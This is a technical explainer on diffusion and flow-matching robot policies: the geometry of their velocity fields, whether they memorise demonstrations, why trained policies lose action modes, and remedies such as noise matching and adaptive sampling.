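How strongly the field pulls neighbouring paths together or apart depends on its Jacobian J, the D × D table of slopes that gives the change in each component of the velocity when one coordinate of x changes. When x changes, the softmax weights shift, and by an amount that depends on how much the possible demonstrations still differ. Differentiating the weights gives

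J = s/(1−s)³ · Cov(a | x_s = x) − I/(1−s)

Here I is the identity matrix, and Cov is the covariance matrix of the demonstrations still compatible with x, which contains the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Wan et al. and Rao et al. both derive this relation.

The first term pushes neighbouring paths apart in directions where the remaining actions differ, and the second pulls them together equally in all directions. In any direction, the push is stronger than the pull if the variance of the remaining actions in that direction exceeds (1−s)²/s. At x = 0 in the two-action example the variance is 1, and setting (1−s)²/s equal to 1 gives s ≈ 0.38 again.

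This threshold falls quickly, from 0.5 at s = 0.5 to 0.05 at s = 0.8 and 0.011 at s = 0.9, so late in flow time even slight remaining ambiguity makes neighbouring paths diverge. In the example, the posterior mean switches from nearly −1 to nearly +1 over a zone around the midpoint. The width of this zone is roughly proportional to (1−s)²/s. At s = 0.9, the velocity goes from about −10 to about +10 between x = −0.03 and x = 0.03. A plotting grid with a spacing of 0.3 misses this zone, so the plot shows two sinks with a clean break between them.

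Few samples reach these steep slopes. At s = 0.8, only about one sample in 13,000 is within 0.05 of the midpoint. Almost all the others have only one compatible demonstration left, so their covariance is close to zero and only the contraction remains. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2025) connects the directions in which paths diverge with how quickly uncertainty about the finished sample is resolved. That rate peaks around the split.

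The late field is also sensitive to the data. Near a demonstration a_i, v is approximately (a_i − x)/(1−s), so moving that demonstration by ε changes the arrows by ε/(1−s), as *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching* (Ruthotto and Treister, 2026) points out. At s = 0.95, a shift of 0.01 changes the arrows by 0.2 but moves the endpoint by only 0.01. Two policies trained on slightly different recordings may therefore have visibly different arrows in a late snapshot and still produce almost the same actions.

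J is symmetric because the covariance matrix in the identity is symmetric, and a field with a symmetric Jacobian can't circulate around a point. The exact field therefore has no whirlpools in the coordinates used for training, either in a complete two-dimensional plot or in a slice. Trained networks don't have to satisfy this constraint, as Stančević and Ambrogioni note for learned scores, so a whirlpool in a plot of a trained policy is a sign of approximation error unless a projection or a change of axes created it.

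### In what sense a demonstration is an attractor

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is usually a state that nearby paths approach as time goes to infinity, under rules that stay the same. Denoising ends at s = 1, and its field changes all the time. The word still applies after a change of clock. Wan and colleagues replace flow time by λ = log(s/(1−s)) and the position x by y = x/s, which turns the equation of motion into

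dy/dλ = posterior mean − y

Using λ removes the division by 1−s and moves s = 1 to λ = ∞. Paths then approach a demonstration without reaching it at any finite λ, as they would an ordinary attractor. In flow time, they reach it at s = 1 because their velocity toward it, per unit of remaining distance, grows as 1/(1−s).

Wan and colleagues distinguish two properties of sets. A set is attracting if paths get closer to it and reach it in the limit, and absorbing if a path that has entered it stays inside. For a finite set of demonstrations, both properties hold late in flow time. Once y is closer to one demonstration than to any other by a large enough margin, the path stays in that region and ends at that demonstration. They estimate that this stage begins earlier for demonstrations that are repeated often or lie far from the rest.

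Single actions are attractors only if many demonstrations coincide there or the set is finite. Suppose instead that the demonstrated actions themselves follow a standard Gaussian. The exact path is then

x(s) = z·√(s² + (1−s)²)

The path that starts at noise value z moves inwards to 0.71·z at s = 0.5 and back out to z at s = 1. Every path ends where it began, and no single action attracts paths, even though all the early arrows point at 0. If the demonstrations form separate continuous clusters, each cluster as a whole attracts paths, but the actions inside it remain spread out.

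A resting point in a snapshot is not necessarily an attractor either, as the early one at 0 in the two-action example shows. A running policy never evaluates the field at s = 1, where the formula would divide by zero. With K equal Euler steps, the last evaluation is at s = 1 − 1/K, and if the field is exact, that step lands on the posterior mean computed there.

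## Memorised demonstrations as endpoints of denoising

The exact velocity field for a finite set of demonstrations carries every sample to a recorded action chunk. A trained network only approximates that field, so its samples could end at recorded chunks or at new ones between them. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that policies trained on small datasets almost always generate recorded chunks.

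A typical diffusion policy has more than 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Researchers train it until its loss is low on the training data and high on held-out data. In most of machine learning that is a sign of a bad model, yet the robots perform well. The lookup-table hypothesis is that they do so because the policy has memorised its demonstrations. Given a new camera image, the policy in effect finds the most similar training image and outputs the action sequence recorded with it.

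### A star made of 20 points

He and colleagues first trained simple denoising networks on points from the outline of a star. The problem has two coordinates and no observation, so a single plot can show the training points, starting noise, denoising lines and endpoints. They combined two network sizes with two training sets.

| Network | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
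| About 146 parameters | Endpoints are erratic | Endpoints form a hexagon |
| About 9.5 million parameters | Endpoints lie on the training points | Endpoints trace the star |

The small network fails on 20 points even though they are only 40 numbers. It has to produce a velocity for every position in the plane at every noise level, which is much harder than storing a list of the points.

The large network with 20 points is the case that resembles a robot policy. Its denoising lines converge on the training points, leaving the outline between those points empty. The exact field predicts this, and it would also send 5 per cent of the starting noise to each point.

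With 100,000 training points, the large network's endpoints trace the whole star. The plot can't show whether this is generalisation, as He and colleagues read it, or memorisation. If the outline is 10 units long, neighbouring training points are on average 0.0001 units apart, too close to see whether an endpoint lies on one of them or between two. The network has about 47 parameters for every number in the training set, so it may be able to memorise the set. The difference would hardly matter for a robot, because with demonstrations that dense, the nearest one is nearly right.

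In the same experiment with an ellipse, a rectangle and a heart, the large network filled in the curve where a few training points happened to lie close together, and it reproduced whole segments of the ellipse. Across wider gaps it produced only isolated points. A single policy may therefore interpolate in the parts of a task that the demonstrations cover densely and replay recordings elsewhere.

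### Thirty cup positions

For the robot experiment, He and colleagues used the published Diffusion Policy code to train an arm to grasp a cup. They recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup at evenly spaced positions, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. Each position had exactly one demonstration, so multiple valid modes could not explain any variation in the policy's output. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the wrist.

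They then tested it in four kinds of unfamiliar situation:

- The cup stood between trained positions.
- The cup moved slowly from one trained position to another across the empty square.
- The cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- The cup stayed at a trained position while the scene around it changed. The researchers added objects such as a hammer or a roll of tape, altered the shadows, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

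A policy that generalised over actions should interpolate when the cup is between trained positions and get gradually worse as the cup moves away from them. If given a picture of a cat, it should produce erratic actions.

To measure replay, they defined a similarity score. Let r be the sequence that the policy produces, and let 1 and 2 be the training sequences closest and second closest to it. With s(·,·) as the average distance between matching points of two sequences, the score is

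S = 1 − s(r, 1)/s(1, 2)

An exact replay scores 1, and a sequence halfway between the two training sequences scores 0.5. Interpolation between more than two can score lower. For example, if the training cup positions form a square grid and the correct sequence shifts in proportion to the cup's displacement, a policy that interpolated perfectly would score 0.29 with the cup at the centre of a grid square, and 0.62 on average over random positions.

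The scores were close to 1 at the trained positions, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because a policy that generalised well would also reproduce the demonstration there. At the intermediate positions, which are more informative, the output closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. The policy also stayed close to recorded sequences when the cup crossed the empty square or left the camera's view. With distractors in the scene, the score for the nearest training sequence remained near 1.

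### Replaying a sequence and choosing the right one

The score supports the claim that the endpoints are training sequences, but it doesn't measure whether the policy chooses the right one. A robot that reaches to the left when the cup is on the right can still score 1 if someone once demonstrated that reach. He and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about how effective the actions are.

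Their distractor tests show the difference. When the images were far from anything in training, the policy tended to fall back on one or two particular training sequences. Even with a cat or a dog in place of the fixed camera's view, the output closely resembled a recording. (The wrist camera was still showing the real scene, so the input as a whole was not pure nonsense.)

In an endpoint plot, an unfamiliar observation can produce a tight cluster on top of a recorded chunk, just as a familiar one does. A tight cluster is therefore not evidence that the observation is familiar.

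He and colleagues separately tested whether the right sequence was chosen. At the trained positions, the diffusion policy always retrieved the right sequence and completed every grasp. A plain search for the training images with the most similar pixels also retrieved the right sequence every time, but it completed only 63.3 per cent of the grasps on the robot, so good retrieval does not guarantee a good grasp. In seven altered scenes with the cup at a trained position, the diffusion policy retrieved the right sequence five times and the pixel search did so six times.

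They also built an explicit lookup table, called the Action Lookup Table (ALT). It converts the images into a short code, finds the closest code from training and replays the actions stored with it. If even the closest code is too different, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar, which the diffusion policy doesn't do. One version completed every grasp at the trained positions, chose correctly in five of the altered scenes and flagged the other two. It needed about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy. ALT's success shows that a lookup is enough for this task, but it is poor evidence about how the diffusion policy works, since two different mechanisms can solve the same easy problem.

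### Pan and colleagues' objection

Pan and colleagues think that a lookup table can't explain why generative policies succeed at precise work. They tested this on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that demands very exact positioning and contact control. Their nearest-neighbour policy finds the five training states closest to the current one and blends the action chunks recorded there, giving closer states more weight. It succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts with chunks of 16 actions, and in 4 per cent or fewer with chunks of 1, 8 or 32. Flow policies on the same task averaged between 54 and 75 per cent, depending on the architecture, and regression policies between 36 and 64. Pan and colleagues concede that a lookup might explain success on simpler tasks such as Can, from the same benchmark suite.

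The 12 per cent result counts against only one lookup table. Others may use a different measure of similarity or blend chunks, and both choices can greatly change the result. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) varied both on a simulated task in which one arm hands a cube to another. With 40 human demonstrations, replaying the single nearest chunk succeeded in 60.5 per cent of trials, while blending over thousands of stored frames succeeded in 14.5 per cent. The measure of similarity mattered even more. In early tests, blending never worked with an encoder that had learned only visual appearance, but worked 70 per cent of the time with one that had also learned to group frames with similar future actions. A diffusion policy could have learned a much better measure of similarity than the raw distance between states that Pan and colleagues used.

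Pan and colleagues also chose not to measure what flow policies produce. The claim by He and colleagues is about endpoints, so the direct check would be to measure how far a flow policy's chunks on Tool-Hang lie from the nearest recorded chunk.

They call it manifold adherence, meaning that a policy's actions stay plausible when the observation is unfamiliar. To create such observations, they slightly disturb an expert's action in the simulator and let the robot end up in a state that nobody demonstrated. They then find the nearest training states and collect the actions recorded there as the columns of a matrix A. For the policy's action a, the off-manifold norm is

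min over c of |a − A·c|

which is the distance from a to the closest linear combination of the neighbours' actions. On Tool-Hang, flow policies had a lower norm than regression policies, although the two did about equally well at predicting held-out expert actions. A stripped-down policy that refines its first guess once also had a low norm. Pan and colleagues suggest that this repeated refinement, with noise added during training, keeps actions plausible, but they say that they can't yet explain why.

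An exact copy of a neighbour's action has a norm of zero, so a low norm is compatible with memorisation. But because the weights in c can take any value, other combinations of the neighbours' actions also have a norm of zero. In the obstacle example, with neighbours at −1 and +1, the action 0 has a norm of zero even though it hits the obstacle. A low norm therefore can't distinguish replay from interpolation, or a sensible blend from a useless one.

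In both accounts, denoising keeps the output close to demonstrated actions even when the observation is strange, but they differ on whether stored sequences are enough. The tasks may partly explain this difference, because a gripper can probably close on a cup from slightly the wrong place, whereas Tool-Hang leaves almost no room for error. The strange observations also vary widely, from a robot arm slightly out of place to a photograph of a dog. The cup experiment provides good evidence of replay, but whether flow policies replay recordings on precise tasks like Tool-Hang remains open.

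### How memorisation grows during training

He et al. call memorisation beneficial, partly because of an experiment with early stopping. They held back a third of their data and found that the loss on it was lowest around training step 650. At that point the policy still could not accurately reproduce even its training actions. This shows that step 650 is too early to stop, but not that the later gains came from memorising, since a network trained for only 650 steps may have learned very little.

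In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) separated the two more carefully. From 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task, they trained one diffusion policy on 200 and another on a different 200. They gave both policies the same held-out observations and the same denoising noise. As training went on, the policies' outputs first became more alike, then less alike.

Over the same period, each policy's samples moved closer to its own training set. Sun and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance from the policy's samples to their nearest training actions by the same distance for held-out expert actions. The similarity score for the cup robot has no such human baseline.

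The growing disagreement between the policies suggests memorisation, which closeness to the training data alone would not show. Human recordings contain jitter, so a policy that outputs the smooth average of many recordings will be nearer to each of them than another human recording would be. If the jitter is independent, the squared distance is half that between two recordings. But if two policies had both learned this average, their outputs would become increasingly similar.

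The change was concentrated near the end of denoising, where later versions of the policy did worse on held-out actions than earlier ones, even though they did better on the training data at every noise level. For observations with few similar demonstrations, the decline was larger and began earlier in denoising. This fits the exact velocity field, in which few recorded chunks remain compatible with the partly denoised action late in denoising.

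An endpoint plot in the same work shows the effect for one held-out observation, with 64 samples from epoch 50 and 64 from epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The samples from epoch 800 cluster more tightly, but the best of them is further from the expert's action than the best from epoch 50.

Longer training made the policies more consistent but narrower. Average success kept rising or levelled off, while the chance of at least one success in many attempts began to fall. On a real robot with 680 training demonstrations of a harder version of Push-T, the policy from epoch 46 beat the one from epoch 200 by 10 per cent in single attempts, and by 20 per cent when one success in five attempts was enough. So the heavy overfitting that He and colleagues recommend can go too far.

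### Large datasets and large models

The cup experiment used 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for larger datasets. They expect policies to generalise once the data are dense enough, but in 2025 they thought robotics was still a long way from that point.

The total size of a dataset is a poor guide to its density. Researchers often pretrain a large model on a huge collection of robot data and then fine-tune it on about 50 demonstrations per task, so the fine-tuning data may still be sparse. Sun and colleagues trained π0.5 on 65 simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, and it also lost some of its rarer successes late in training. Memorisation is a plausible cause but not a demonstrated one, because they measured distances to the training data only for smaller policies.

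Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, measured those distances for large models. They used 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. For eight public models, they compared each generated chunk with the nearest training chunk from the same task. The median squared error was between 0.62 and 0.99 times the value for held-out human chunks.

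All eight models therefore stay closer to the training data than a person repeating the task would, but they don't replay it exactly, since that would give a ratio of 0. We would also expect ratios between 0.5 and 1 from a policy that only smooths out human jitter. On this evidence, the near-exact copying seen in the cup experiment does not occur in large models, even when they are fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations per task.

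The similarity score would not suit this comparison well, because it depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. A policy that misses the nearest recorded sequence by 5 millimetres scores 0.9 when neighbouring sequences are 50 millimetres apart and 0.5 when they are 10 millimetres apart. A larger dataset could therefore lower the score even if the policy's accuracy stayed the same.

Several other studies infer memorisation from success rates, which is less direct. Grachev and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour policy that solved 91.7 per cent of LIBERO episodes without policy training, against 97.7 per cent for π0.5. Its success rate fell to 78.6 per cent when it replayed only the nearest demonstration, so blending helped here, unlike in the cube task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90 per cent largely to rote memorisation. But even if a lookup table can solve a benchmark,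 a given model may solve it another way.

In a harder test, Wang shifted every object by 6 centimetres, and SmolVLA's success rate fell from 79.0 to 35.9 per cent. The success rate of a policy built on explicit retrieval fell by a similar amount, from 92.9 to 53.5 per cent. This drop would be expected if SmolVLA relied on stored motions, but a model that misjudged the new positions would also fail. Plotting SmolVLA's endpoints with the recorded chunks would help distinguish the two explanations.

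Memorisation also occurs in models that don't use denoising. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MaskVLA* that OpenVLA-OFT, a large model that predicts actions by regression, severely memorised trajectories after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task. The model often closed its gripper near an object instead of on it, and failed to find objects again after small disturbances. Hiding the main camera's image in a small share of training examples raised average success from 63.0 to 79.8 per cent. Jiang and colleagues inferred memorisation from the model's failures and from maps of the image regions that influenced it, but didn't measure how close its actions came to the recorded ones.

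## Whether trained policies keep more than one mode

When two actions are equally common, the exact velocity field carries half of the noise to each, but a trained network may carry nearly all of it to one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and why. Much of the dispute concerns Push-T, a task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block across a flat surface until it covers a T-shaped target. In the simulated version, the block and the pusher start at random positions, and the training set contains 200 human demonstrations. Each command is two numbers, and the score is the share of the target that the block covers.

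### The 2023 claim

Chi and colleagues wrote that Diffusion Policy learns to approach the contact point on the block "equally likely from left or right". Their evidence is a figure of the pusher's paths from one state, drawn with the best-performing saved version of the network. It shows that this network could go around either side from that state. The caption doesn't give the number of paths on each side, so the figure doesn't establish that the two were equally likely, or that a second training run would give the same result.

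They made a similar claim about tasks whose parts a robot can do in any order, such as the simulated kitchen. Their evidence was a higher success rate than rival methods, which is even weaker evidence because a policy that always chose the same order could also succeed every time.

### Samples at ambiguous states

Pan and colleagues looked for multiple modes at ambiguous states in three tasks, where they should be easiest to find. At each state, they drew many action chunks from a flow policy, changing only the starting noise. On Push-T, they used a state on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equivalent. In the kitchen task, they used an initial state from which the robot could begin several different subtasks. On Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, they used a state just before contact, where the demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time.

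The samples formed a single cluster in all three tasks, and on Push-T every path went to the same side. Pan and colleagues also estimated how well the robot would do after each sampled action. The actions with good estimated outcomes were scattered throughout the cluster and did not form a group of their own.

The kitchen result differs from that of Pearce and colleagues, whose samples formed two clusters at the start of a kitchen run. Their policy used a different network and a sampler that adds fresh noise, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

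### What averaging the actions can reveal

Pan and colleagues then ran each policy three ways: always starting from zero noise, starting from random noise as usual, and executing the average of 64 sampled actions.

| Way of running the policy | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of 64 actions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

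If a policy often split evenly between the two sides of the block, its average action would push straight into the block, and the score should drop sharply. The drops are small, so frequent, even splits are unlikely.

The test is much less sensitive to other kinds of split. If a policy chooses +1 in 97.6 per cent of samples and −1 in the rest, the average is 0.95, close to the common action. Some averages are also harmless. For example, the average of a short pause and a long one is a medium pause. A robot can also recover from a rare bad average, because a slightly wrong push takes it off the axis of symmetry, where one side is clearly better.

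The good scores with zero noise are even weaker evidence about whether a policy keeps more than one mode. In the exact velocity field for two equally common actions, a path that starts from zero noise ends at the useless midpoint between them, but a slight asymmetry in a trained network would send it to one side.

To remove ambiguity from the training data, Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations with a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise. Flow policies trained on these recordings succeeded 72 per cent of the time and regression policies 64 per cent, compared with 78 and 58 per cent on the human data. Flow stayed ahead even without ambiguity in the data, so capturing multiple modes can't be its only advantage. The gap did shrink from 20 points to 8, perhaps because part of the original gap came from ambiguity, or because the new recordings were easier to imitate.

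Results for large models are similar. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* sampled 16-action chunks from Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T N1.5 at 300 fixed observations per model. It fitted one Gaussian to the movement commands and another to the rotation commands, then compared each with the samples along many one-dimensional projections. For the Xiaomi model, the typical mismatch was close to what samples from a true Gaussian would give, and for GR00T it was somewhat larger. This measure can understate a split between two modes because each group of commands has 48 coordinates, and a typical random projection shrinks the gap between the modes to about a seventh of its length.

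The same researchers also trained a small readout to predict each model's average action, and executed that average. On 50 simulated household tasks, the Xiaomi readout succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time, against 58.2 per cent for the full model. For GR00T, the rates were 19.7 and 23.1 per cent. GR00T's largest drop was on multi-step tasks it had seen in training, where success fell from 15.4 to 7.8 per cent. Errors in the predicted average may explain some of that drop, so it isn't clear evidence that GR00T keeps more than one mode.

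### Two modes or one abrupt switch

Pan and colleagues attribute the single clusters to sparse data. Almost every recorded observation is unique and comes with one action. Suppose one demonstrator went left and another went right at two nearly identical observations. A network can fit these data by keeping both actions available at both observations, or by learning a single action that switches abruptly as the observation changes. They conclude that their policies learned the switch, but accept that a flow policy can learn both modes if the data contain two actions for the same state.

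In the kitchen task, regression policies varied the order of the subtasks about as much as flow policies did over 1,000 runs. A regression policy outputs only one action for each observation, so the variation must have come from differences between observations.

Losing a mode may do no harm in a single run, since the robot needs only one action that works. It becomes a problem when something blocks the preferred route, or when another program has to choose among several proposals. Further training with rewards also depends on variety, because it can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes tries.

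### Ten policies trained on symmetric data

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ruled out unbalanced data as the cause. They started Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so the robot could rotate it clockwise or anticlockwise. In every training batch, half the examples were mirror images of the other half. They trained ten diffusion policies that differed only in their random seed and ran each 50 times.

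On average, 97.6 per cent of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other. A balanced policy would score about 56 per cent, because one direction usually comes out slightly ahead by chance. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed, so the task didn't favour either.

Zhang and colleagues then compared these networks with the exact denoiser, which they computed from the demonstrated chunks for the same observation. Both used the same sampler and the same 256 noise samples. They matched each generated chunk to the nearest demonstrated one. The exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different demonstrated chunks, spread over both directions. The trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average, and three of the networks matched only one. The sampler's steps can't be the cause, because they preserved both directions with the exact denoiser.

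He et al. saw their cup-grasping policy reproduce actions from only one or two recordings when the camera images were unusual. On Push-T, the policy's outputs narrowed in a similar way at an observation for which the training data contained many action chunks.

### The modality-response range

To locate the fault, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the network's prediction depends on the noisy chunk. They averaged the chunks in each mode, moved the noisy input along the line between the two averages, and recorded the clean chunk that the network predicted at each point. An ideal network would predict the posterior mean. The modality-response range is how much the prediction changes along the line.

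At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the range was 4.29 for the exact denoiser and 0.24 for the trained networks, or 5.6 per cent of the exact value. The trained networks predicted almost the same chunk whichever side the noisy input was on.

If the predicted chunk didn't depend on the input, the velocity field would be the field for one demonstration, and all noise would end at its single sink. If the prediction depends on the input only weakly, paths have little time to separate. In the earlier example with actions at −1 and +1, neighbouring paths start to separate once the posterior mean changes faster than the input, which happens at s ≈ 0.38 with the exact field. If the prediction's slope with respect to the input were only 5.6 per cent of the exact slope at every flow time, separation would start at s ≈ 0.79, when a ten-step sampler has two steps left.

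### How a network could lose a mode

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to how training pairs actions with noise. Standard training gives every chunk an independent random noise sample, so the noise carries no information about the mode. A clockwise chunk and an anticlockwise chunk can look alike once mixed with noise, and the best prediction for such an input is their average.

They argue that robot actions are especially prone to this overlap because chunks have few coordinates and lie close together. Small differences add up to a larger distance when there are more coordinates, but the noise along the line between two chunks has the same spread in any dimension. If two chunks of 16 commands, with two numbers per command, differ by 0.2 in every coordinate, then D is 32 and the chunks are 1.13 apart. By the formula for two demonstrations, their paths begin to separate at s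 ≈ 0.57. Two camera images with 602,112 numbers each that also differed by 0.2 in every number would be 155 apart, and their paths would begin to separate at s ≈ 0.0002. An image model therefore has almost all of flow time to move towards one of the two images, while the robot policy has less than half.

The exact denoiser also predicts the average at first and separates the two directions later, so averaging alone doesn't remove a mode. But the trained network has to learn this change from one shared prediction to two. If its response is too weak, denoising finishes before the paths have separated. Small accidents of training then bias the shared prediction towards one side, and almost all the noise samples end up there. Zhang and colleagues add that the robot's movement may amplify this bias during a run, since each push changes the next observation.

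### Matching noise to actions

Their remedy changes only the pairing, leaving the network, the loss and the run-time sampler the same. For each batch, they draw as many noise samples as there are chunks, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Before measuring distances, they rescale every action coordinate to the same spread. Training needs no mode labels, because chunks from the same mode tend to lie close together and so are paired with similar noise.

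In the example with −1 and +1, matching within a large balanced batch would pair nearly all the negative noise with −1 and nearly all the positive noise with +1. At x = 0.5 and s = 0, random pairing makes the ideal arrow −0.5, which points towards the useless middle. Matching makes it 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which points towards +1. The two groups of paths are then separate from the start, so the network doesn't have to learn a later split.

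Zhang and colleagues illustrate the matching on Push-T by plotting the noise samples used in training. The axes are projections onto a direction related to the difference between the modes and a perpendicular direction with no particular meaning. Each dot is coloured by the mode of its partner chunk. The colours mix under random pairing but largely separate under matching. The plot confirms that the matching worked, but it doesn't show where a trained policy sends each noise sample. The evidence for that comes from the runs and from the response range, which rose from 0.24 to 1.93, about 45 per cent of the exact value.

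The table below gives the results, in per cent, for tasks with two modes. In every task but Push-T, the modes differ in which arm the robot uses, or uses first. The score is coverage for Push-T and success for the others.

| Task | Rarer mode, random pairing | Rarer mode, matching | Score, random pairing | Score, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4 | 35.0 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3 | 20.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
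| Place Bread | 4.4 | 33.3 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 0 | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 90 |

The two results from a real humanoid robot come from one trained network per method, so they are much less certain than the Push-T result. Even on Push-T, the share of the rarer direction varied widely across the ten networks trained with matching, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points.

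On two simulated tasks with four modes each, the standard policy left one mode unused. With matching, the policy used that mode in 16 per cent of runs when placing a shoe and 11 per cent when rotating a QR code. Overall success fell from 100 to 93.3 per cent on the shoe task and from 86.7 to 73.3 per cent on the QR code task. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the recovered modes, which succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts on the shoe task and 40 per cent on the QR code task.

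The matching may have another drawback because it ignores the observation. At a moment when all demonstrations move right, the noise paired with them will come mostly from one part of the Gaussian, but at run time the policy draws from all of it. The policy will therefore start from some points that the network rarely saw with that observation.

The results also depend on when matching starts. Starting at the first epoch gave Push-T coverage of only 90.3 per cent. Starting at epoch 50 gave the results in the table, and starting at epoch 100 raised the share of runs taking the preferred direction from 65 to 77 per cent. Zhang and colleagues start matching once the task score reaches 60 per cent, as long as every mode still appears in test runs. Someone therefore has to recognise the modes to choose the starting point, although the training uses no labels.

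### How much of the explanation is tested

The experiments show that the trained networks respond too weakly to the noisy input, and that replacing random pairing with matching strengthens the response and brings modes back. They don't show that random pairing made the correct response too hard to learn, because matching also changes the ideal field.

The claim about the role of dimension rests on a geometric argument. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it by varying the chunk dimension on the same task. The differences between seeds are consistent with the idea that small chance events in training determine the direction, but the researchers didn't trace such an event through training.

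In the same paper, the standard policies used several modes early in training and fewer as training went on, which doesn't fit the explanation well. If the correct response were merely hard to learn, more training should have improved it. Something in later training seems to remove modes, and overfitting is an obvious candidate.

### The number of actions per observation

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the sparse-data explanation directly. In its artificial task, observations and actions have 16 numbers each. An action succeeds if one of its numbers falls in any of four intervals, whose positions depend on one number of the observation. The other action numbers are random and don't affect success. Every training set had 1,000 observation-action pairs, made up of 1,000 observations with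 one action each, 100 with ten each, or ten with 100 each.

All three policies memorised their training actions. The policy trained with one action per observation therefore produced a single mode at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of ten revealed hardly any others. The policy trained with 100 actions per observation spread its samples evenly over all four modes. Memorisation thus preserves multiple modes only if the data contain several actions for the same observation.

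Denser training data also helped. With 100,000 pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others, and its samples no longer lay close to individual training actions. It had learned to combine information from neighbouring observations.

For robots, Chew Chia and colleagues propose asking the demonstrator for several actions from exactly the same state. This is easy in simulation, where the program can reset the scene, or with a motion planner, which computes a plan without moving anything. They tested the idea on a simulated truck-unloading task with four possible grasps in the state shown. Ten samples from a policy trained this way covered three of the grasps, while ten from a conventionally trained policy all approached the same one.

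This explanation fits the humanoid tasks of Zhang and colleagues, in which each camera image comes with one demonstrated action. It fits their Push-T result less well, because the trained networks lost one direction even though the exact denoiser found many chunks in both directions for one observation. Training on the data of Chew Chia and colleagues with and without noise matching would be a useful next experiment.

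### A task in which all four routes survive

Standard training doesn't always lose modes. In a simulated navigation task, a point has to pass a wall by one of four routes. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) ran an ordinary flow-matching policy on this task 1,000 times, and the 939 successful runs split 188, 242, 267 and 242 across the four routes. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) found a similar balance on the same task, with 20, 24, 29 and 24 runs out of 100. The two teams overlap, so the results aren't fully independent. Both papers also count whole runs, and those counts alone don't prove that the policy had four modes at a single observation.

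Jia and colleagues trained their policy on 200 demonstrations for only 50 epochs. When they added a penalty on the distance between the generated action and the demonstrated one, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4. That penalty, a form of regression, pulled the policy towards the central routes.

On real robots, they found that ordinary flow matching drifted towards one mode when it had few demonstrations or trained for too long. They suspect that the network overfits to small differences in the robot's starting pose and the background. If so, the network may match an observation that looks ambiguous to a person with a single recording. This agrees with the sparse-data explanation and with the gradual loss of modes that Zhang and colleagues saw.

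### Modes at only some moments of a task

The navigation task needs several modes at the junction where the routes divide, but only one while the point passes through a narrow gate. Jia and colleagues designed MARS, short for Modality-Adaptive Robot Sampling, around this difference. Instead of pure noise, MARS starts each coordinate from

(1 − w) · recent action + w · noise

where a small network chooses w, between 0 and 1, from the current observation. With w near 0, the starting point is almost fixed and so is the resulting action. With w near 1, the policy behaves like ordinary flow matching.

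To decide during training when variety is necessary, Jia and colleagues search the demonstrations for moments with similar recent actions and measure how much the next actions differ. If the starting points are less spread out than the next actions, a penalty pushes w up. Otherwise the rest of the loss pulls it down, because recent actions usually lie closer to the next action than random noise does. MARS also takes more denoising steps when w is large.

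On four real-robot tasks, MARS took about 5 milliseconds to generate a chunk, compared with about 28 for ordinary flow matching, and its average success was 16.67 per cent higher. In three of the tasks, MARS also divided its runs slightly more evenly between the modes. However, Jia and colleagues ran each policy only ten times on at least two of these tasks, so small differences in balance are weak evidence.

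Ma and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how strongly the possible actions diverge at each moment. Its output peaked near the states where routes separate and stayed low where they share the same motion. Such an estimate could help choose observations for endpoint plots. The choice matters because even a policy that has kept all four routes should produce a single cluster at the narrow gate.

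## How the starting noise selects the action

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise z and the observation o determine the finished action chunk, a = F(o, z). Fixing o and colouring each point of noise space by the mode of its chunk gives a map of the basins, the regions of noise that lead to the same mode. This map shows which noises produce the policy's actions, whereas an endpoint plot shows only the actions.

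### Drawing and reading a basin map

For D = 2, a basin map can use the same grid as a snapshot of arrows. The colour of each grid point shows the mode of the finished action reached by integrating from that point. With 61 points per axis and ten integration steps, the map takes 37,210 network evaluations.

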